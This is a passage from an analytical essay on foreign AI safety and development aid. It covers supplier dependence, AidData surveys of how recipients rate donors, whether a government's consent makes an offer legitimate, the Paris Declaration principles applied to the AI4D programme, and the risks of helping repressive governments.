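The main objection is that several suppliers may each control a different layer of the same system. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain has launched a platform that runs on an open Chinese model, while the kingdom relies on the American company Nvidia for advanced chips, and neither supplier can replace the other. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes a similar mixture across the Gulf, where Chinese companies have spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecom networks and Washington now uses chip sales to win partners over.

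Suppose that each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in any year, independently of the others. If three suppliers can each provide the whole service, it stops only if all three withdraw, which has a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If each instead controls a layer that the service needs, it stops when any one of them withdraws, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The risk with a single supplier of everything would be 10 per cent, so a country that spreads its purchases across layers can be more exposed than one that buys everything from the same supplier.

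In practice the risks are not independent, because a crisis over Taiwan, for example, could lead both Washington and Beijing to cut a country off. Some layers are also easier to keep than others. Saudi Arabia can keep running a Chinese model it has already downloaded, so Beijing's hold over it is fairly weak. TechCentral reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its best models, which could strengthen that hold by leaving Saudi Arabia without newer versions.

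New suppliers do not always add a real alternative. In Kenya, G42 was Microsoft's partner, so the two companies made one joint offer. Neither India nor the Gulf states make the most advanced AI chips, so their data centres depend on imports. Nxtra's centre may give Kenya another place to rent computing power without reducing its exposure to American export rules.

Donors may also try to stop recipients from mixing suppliers. IFP warns Washington that selling hardware alone lets Chinese companies install their own software on American chips. It prefers American cloud services partly because a Chinese competitor would then have to match the chips, the platform and the applications at once. A ministry that wants to keep a choice of suppliers should therefore estimate, for each layer, how long it would take to switch if the supplier left.

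## Surveys and testimony: what recipients want and consider legitimate

Researchers can estimate from the outside how long a ministry would need to replace a supplier, but they have to ask its officials whether the deal seemed fair. No published survey seems to have asked this of people who receive help with AI safety, so the nearest evidence comes from people who have worked with foreign donors in other fields.

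### AidData's surveys

AidData, a research lab at an American university, surveyed leaders in recipient countries in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2024. *Listening to Leaders 2025* (Custer, Horigoshi and colleagues, 2025) compares the four rounds.

For the 2024 round, AidData listed about 66,000 people who held posts that shape policy in 148 countries and territories. The list included government officials, company executives, campaigners, academics, journalists and donors' own local staff. AidData's email reached about 49,000 of them. Only 3,250 (6.6 per cent) answered any questions, and 2,441 rated a donor.

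Respondents picked a policy initiative they had worked on in the previous five years and named the donors that had given them advice or assistance. They then rated how influential each donor had been in the decision to pursue the initiative, and how helpful it had been. AidData defined influence for them as the power to change or affect the policy agenda, and helpfulness as assistance in carrying out policy changes. The table shows the share who answered "quite" or "very" for some of the donors that also offer help with AI.

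| Donor | Respondents who had worked with it | Influential | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 41% | 86% | 89% |
| United States | 40% | 87% | 89% |
| Germany | 27% | 78% | 88% |
| Japan | 25% | 73% | 83% |
| Britain | 18% | 79% | 84% |
| China | 14% | 75% | 81% |
| Canada | 13% | 63% | 82% |
| Average of all rated donors | – | 72% | 82% |

The United States and the European Union scored well on both measures, while China was slightly above average for influence and slightly below for helpfulness. More surprisingly, Canada ranked 55th out of 66 for influence but was about average for helpfulness, so recipients can value a donor that doesn't set their agenda. That is encouraging for AI4D, although the score covers all Canadian aid.

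The influence scores of China, India, Russia and South Africa have each risen by at least 44 percentage points since 2014. But every donor's score rose, and AidData switched from a five-point scale to a four-point one after 2014, so part of the increase may come from the new scale. China entered the ten most influential donors in 2020 but had dropped out by 2024.

When AidData asked what made a donor influential, 41 per cent of respondents chose money or equipment. Respect for the government's authority and access to international experts got 22 per cent each. Respondents most valued a willingness to adapt to the country's needs (40 per cent), followed by long-term planning (24 per cent). Of those who chose long-term planning, 35 per cent said it should include a plan for what happens after the partnership ends.

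Money mattered less than this suggests. An extra $1 million a year in a donor's total aid was associated with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.03 per cent in the probability that a respondent would call that donor influential. At that rate, the roughly $14 million a year that Britain spends on AI4D would raise that probability by less than half a per cent.

### What the ratings leave out

People who answer such a survey may think better of donors than people who ignore it. If one in twenty of those who had worked with the United States answered, and 87 per cent of respondents called it influential but only half of non-respondents agreed, the true share would be about 52 per cent. AidData weights the answers to correct for differences it can observe between respondents and non-respondents, but it can't observe the opinions of people who didn't answer.

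Respondents also rated only donors they had worked with, so the scores leave out the views of officials who turned a donor away. The donors' own staff were among the respondents, but they distort the results less than one might expect, because they rated donors lower than government officials did. The surveys' funders include FCDO, USAID and the World Bank, a possible conflict of interest because respondents were rating British, American and World Bank aid.

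AidData's "influence" also differs from influence in the strict sense. A donor that persuades a health ministry to test the ministry's chatbots scores well even if the donor gains nothing. Officials also can't report influence they haven't noticed, such as a habit of using one country's testing software.

*Aid Management, Trust, and Development Policy Influence*, a journal article based on the 2014 survey, cites evidence that ratings of the World Bank and one American aid agency were associated with independent measures of reform.

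### Whether sending advisers costs a donor influence

Most AI safety capacity-building is technical assistance. In one of AidData's best-known findings, donors that spent a larger share of their aid on technical assistance scored worse for the usefulness of their advice, their influence on reform and their helpfulness (Custer, Rice and colleagues, 2015, *Listening to Leaders*). William & Mary, AidData's university, announced that donors who rely on "highly-paid expert advisers" have less sway with the governments they want to influence.

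The evidence that technical assistance makes a donor's advice less useful was thin. The correlation between the two was −0.35, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. With so few donors, the margin of error runs from about −0.06, almost nothing, to −0.59. Roving Bandit's *Is “technical assistance” counterproductive?* (2015), a blog post, objected that a simple correlation across 44 data points can't establish a cause. The apparent effect was also small. A donor that raised technical assistance from none of its aid to half would score about 0.55 points lower on a five-point scale.

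The later journal article makes a better case, using the answers of more than 1,000 officials in 70 countries and controlling for the quality of each country's institutions. Donors that paid their aid through the recipient government's own financial systems had more influence over reform than donors that relied on technical assistance. The article attributes this to trust, since a donor that hands money to a government treats it as competent and honest, while one that sends its own advisers to work around the government shows distrust. Custer and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that technical assistance weakens a country's ownership of reform and its government's incentive to reform further.

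Causation could also run the other way, because donors may send advisers to governments that were never going to listen. In 2024, officials ranked access to experts among the main reasons for a donor's influence, so they do not dislike experts as such. They may instead object to the donor choosing the expert and the subject.

For AI, this is a bigger problem for a donor that wants influence than for one that wants safety, because a course can teach staff to find faults in a model without changing what their government considers important.

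Training may have a slower effect through personal ties. Officials who had worked for a donor rated its advice more highly, and those who had worked full-time for at least one donor rated advice from newer donors such as China lower. The job may have changed their views, or they may have taken it because they already admired the donor. Fellowships and staff exchanges between AI institutes could create the same loyalty.

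### Opinions of AI partners

Pollsters have asked little about AI partnerships. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. But 16 of the countries were rich, and the question was only about regulation, so a Kenyan could trust European rules most and still prefer American training or a Chinese model.

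A better survey would describe the same offer of help to every official but randomly vary the country making it. Any difference in the answers would then come from which country made the offer.

### What researchers and campaigners ask for

Researchers and campaigners have published much more detailed demands, though they speak for fewer people. Segun and colleagues want an African AI safety institute that would test locally developed models and obtain enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced ones. They also want test sets in more than 25 African languages, public education about AI, a policy based on human rights, and an annual African Union forum that could bargain with technology companies on behalf of all its members. They found evidence of any work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries.

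In their August 2025 paper, they wrote that Africa had no dedicated centre for AI safety. The Cape Town hub opened the following month, and Jonathan Shock, who co-wrote the paper, spoke at its launch. Britain and Canada may have responded to what African researchers wanted, the researchers may have asked for something they knew their funders would support, or both. The paper can't show which mattered more. The hub is much smaller than the continental institute they describe. They address their plan partly to companies and non-profits as possible funders, which could replace dependence on foreign governments with dependence on foreign foundations.

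In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) worry more about whose rules countries adopt. By "Global Majority" they mean economically marginalized countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. They argue that the European Union's AI Act spreads abroad through the "Brussels effect", in which other countries conform to European rules that may not suit their needs or their capacity for enforcement. They praise the African Union's strategy for covering locally important risks, such as electronic waste and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

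Yet these critics of the Brussels effect also fault a Nigerian bill for not sorting AI systems into levels of risk, as the European law does. The criticism may be fair, but it shows that even they find it hard to avoid using European law as the standard. They also cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, so a scholarship in London could leave the student's home country with one fewer expert.

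*Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), published by the South African Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, argues that rules matter less than ownership. It defines sovereignty as the ability to choose one's dependencies "rather than have them imposed". It recommends that the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, pool their resources to build infrastructure.

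South Africa's experience suggests that it lacks more than hardware. In April 2026 its communications minister withdrew a draft AI policy because at least six of the draft's 67 academic references were fabricated. The department had used AI to write the draft and had not checked the result. AI4D researchers had earlier contributed to the country's AI strategy, though nothing connects them with the false references.

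Two coalitions of campaigners went further in July 2026, just before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) declares that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy". It has five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism", the use of poorer countries' labour, minerals, land and water for other people's profit;
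- "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which all countries have duties but some have heavier ones;
- action against corporate impunity;
- fairer global rules for data;
- investment in public computing power for the whole world.

None of the five is for training officials or testing models. The campaigners want to change who owns AI and who profits from it, whereas Segun and colleagues want Africans to have a larger part in existing safety work and would build on Kenya's place in the international testing network. An African institute that tested models well would satisfy Segun and colleagues but would not address the campaigners' main complaint.

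They also disagree about China. Segun and colleagues, like the campaigners, see both Chinese and American companies as part of the problem. SAIIA's plan would need China, which has far more AI infrastructure than the other BRICS countries, so it could replace one South African dependency with another.

Governments have been less wary of China than the campaigners have. Thirteen days after the joint statement criticised the dominance of American and Chinese corporations, 29 governments signed China's agreement to found WAICO. Ministers may want computing power and training soon, and see reform of the world economy as less urgent. They also have an interest in receiving the help themselves. AidData's respondents gave respect for a government's authority as one of the main reasons for a donor's influence, but campaigners who are afraid of that government may want donors to respect its authority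 less.

### Whether a government's consent is enough

One view is that an offer is legitimate if the recipient's government freely accepts it. A foreigner who calls such an agreement illegitimate is claiming to know a country's interests better than its own government does. Governments can refuse, as Kenya did when Microsoft wanted guaranteed public customers for its data centre.

Consent means less when the recipient has no good alternative. As in the earlier bargaining example, a government without a rival offer will voluntarily accept much heavier conditions. A stranded motorist who pays £1,000 for a can of petrol also does so voluntarily, but most people would think the seller had behaved badly.

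The seller could reply that the motorist would be worse off without the petrol. That defence is reasonable if the giver had nothing to do with the recipient's lack of alternatives, but much weaker if the giver helped to remove them, as the United States may have done in Brazil with its chip rule of November 2026. Security may justify the rule, but if Brazil then accepts an American package, its consent is poor evidence that the terms are fair.

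Satisfaction surveys don't show how much choice recipients had. In AidData's surveys, respondents from low-income countries had 66 per cent higher odds of calling a donor helpful than those from high-income countries. Donors may do more good in poor countries, or people with few alternatives may be easier to please. A better test of choice is whether the recipient could still leave. Staying shows continued consent if a government could replace its donor within months, but a government that would lose years of work by leaving may stay because it has to.

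### Self-interest, results and accountability

Useful help can be legitimate even when the donor's motive is selfish. If Kenyan testers find that an AI model gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili and the developer corrects it, people are safer whatever Singapore or Britain hoped to gain. Custer and colleagues recommend that donors look openly for shared interests, because presenting aid as pure altruism has annoyed taxpayers in donor countries.

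But a recipient has to accept or refuse help before it knows the results, and knowing the giver's interests helps it predict them. A ministry should therefore know whether its adviser hopes to work for the company whose system the ministry is considering. Good results also justify only the help that produced them, so a country that received help making a hospital chatbot safer does not owe the giver its vote at the UN.

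It is harder to see what people can do when the results are bad. British ministers answer to British voters, and the people who lost American programmes in 2025 had no vote in the election that led to the cuts. Their own government can complain for them, but sometimes that government has misused the help.

Since 1993, people who believe that a World Bank project has harmed them have been able to ask an independent Inspection Panel to investigate. The panel can't cancel a project, but it can embarrass the Bank. An AI programme could give the same right to a family that lost its benefits because of a system a donor had helped introduce.

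### Applying the Paris Declaration to AI4D

In the 2005 Paris Declaration, donors and recipients agreed on five principles for better aid. The central one is ownership, meaning that recipient countries lead their own development policies and donors support them. The table applies all five to AI4D.

| Principle | What it asks | AI4D's record |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Recipients set the priorities | Researchers in Cape Town chose risks that matter locally, but British and Canadian officials approve plans and budgets |
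| Alignment | Aid follows national strategies and uses local institutions | Public universities run most laboratories; the grants bypass government budgets |
| Harmonisation | Donors coordinate their work | Britain and Canada share one programme, though Kenya's strategy had at least four foreign backers |
| Results | Donors and recipients manage aid by what it changes | The first review mostly counted activities |
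| Mutual accountability | Each side answers to the other | FCDO reviewed the programme itself; no recipient sits on its executive committee |

AI4D does fairly well on using local institutions but poorly on accountability. It would help if African and Asian members had two seats on the committee, and if grantees rated their funders in an anonymous survey and FCDO published the answers.

The table does not specify who the recipient is. A donor that pays university researchers to advise on policy may weaken ownership if the recipient is the government, because ministers did not choose the researchers. If the recipient is the public, independent researchers may strengthen ownership by giving people evidence to use against a careless ministry. Reality of Aid takes the second view and calls for "democratic ownership", in which people have a say in what their government does.

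The difference affects how one judges the declaration's record. In 2011 the OECD reported that donors and recipients had met only one of the declaration's 13 global targets, the one on coordinating technical cooperation. Yet five years later Reality of Aid still complained of a lack of ownership. Both can be right, because the target measured whether technical cooperation fitted government strategies, not whether citizens helped write them.

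### Help for repressive governments

A government that jails its critics might ask for help against criminals who use AI to attack foreign banks from its territory. Its request would be weak evidence of what its citizens want. But refusing would leave the victims of the attacks exposed because of a government they had no part in choosing.

Helping an increasingly authoritarian government can be right. Belarus was already sliding into dictatorship when the last nuclear warheads left in 1996, and few people would argue that they should have stayed. But nobody could have used their removal against the opposition, whereas governments can use skills and software that way. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, and that activists feared abuse because of the government's human rights record.

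The donor should therefore ask what the recipient government could do to its own people with the help that it couldn't do before. Repairing weaknesses in a bank's or a hospital's computers adds very little to the government's power. Training police to trace anonymous accounts could add a great deal. So could an early warning system that Segun and colleagues propose, which would spot inflammatory messages in languages such as Oromo so that the authorities and others could act quickly. In a country with independent courts it might prevent violence, but a dictator could use it to find dissidents. Segun and colleagues put human rights first in their plan, and a donor that funded the system without that part would be funding something they did not ask for.

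Greater safety abroad can't simply cancel out such harm. A dissident who goes to prison gains nothing from a safer bank in London, and nobody asked whether the dissident would accept the risk. The Samaritan's dilemma applies here too, because a giver whose own banks benefit from the aid will be tempted to overlook abuse.

Help to a repressive government can be legitimate when it mainly protects people, adds little to the government's power over them, and can be withdrawn. For police work, the giver could keep the investigative tools and consider each request separately, refusing any that concerned speech. The giver would catch fewer criminals that way, and some attacks on its banks would succeed that a fully trained police force might have prevented.
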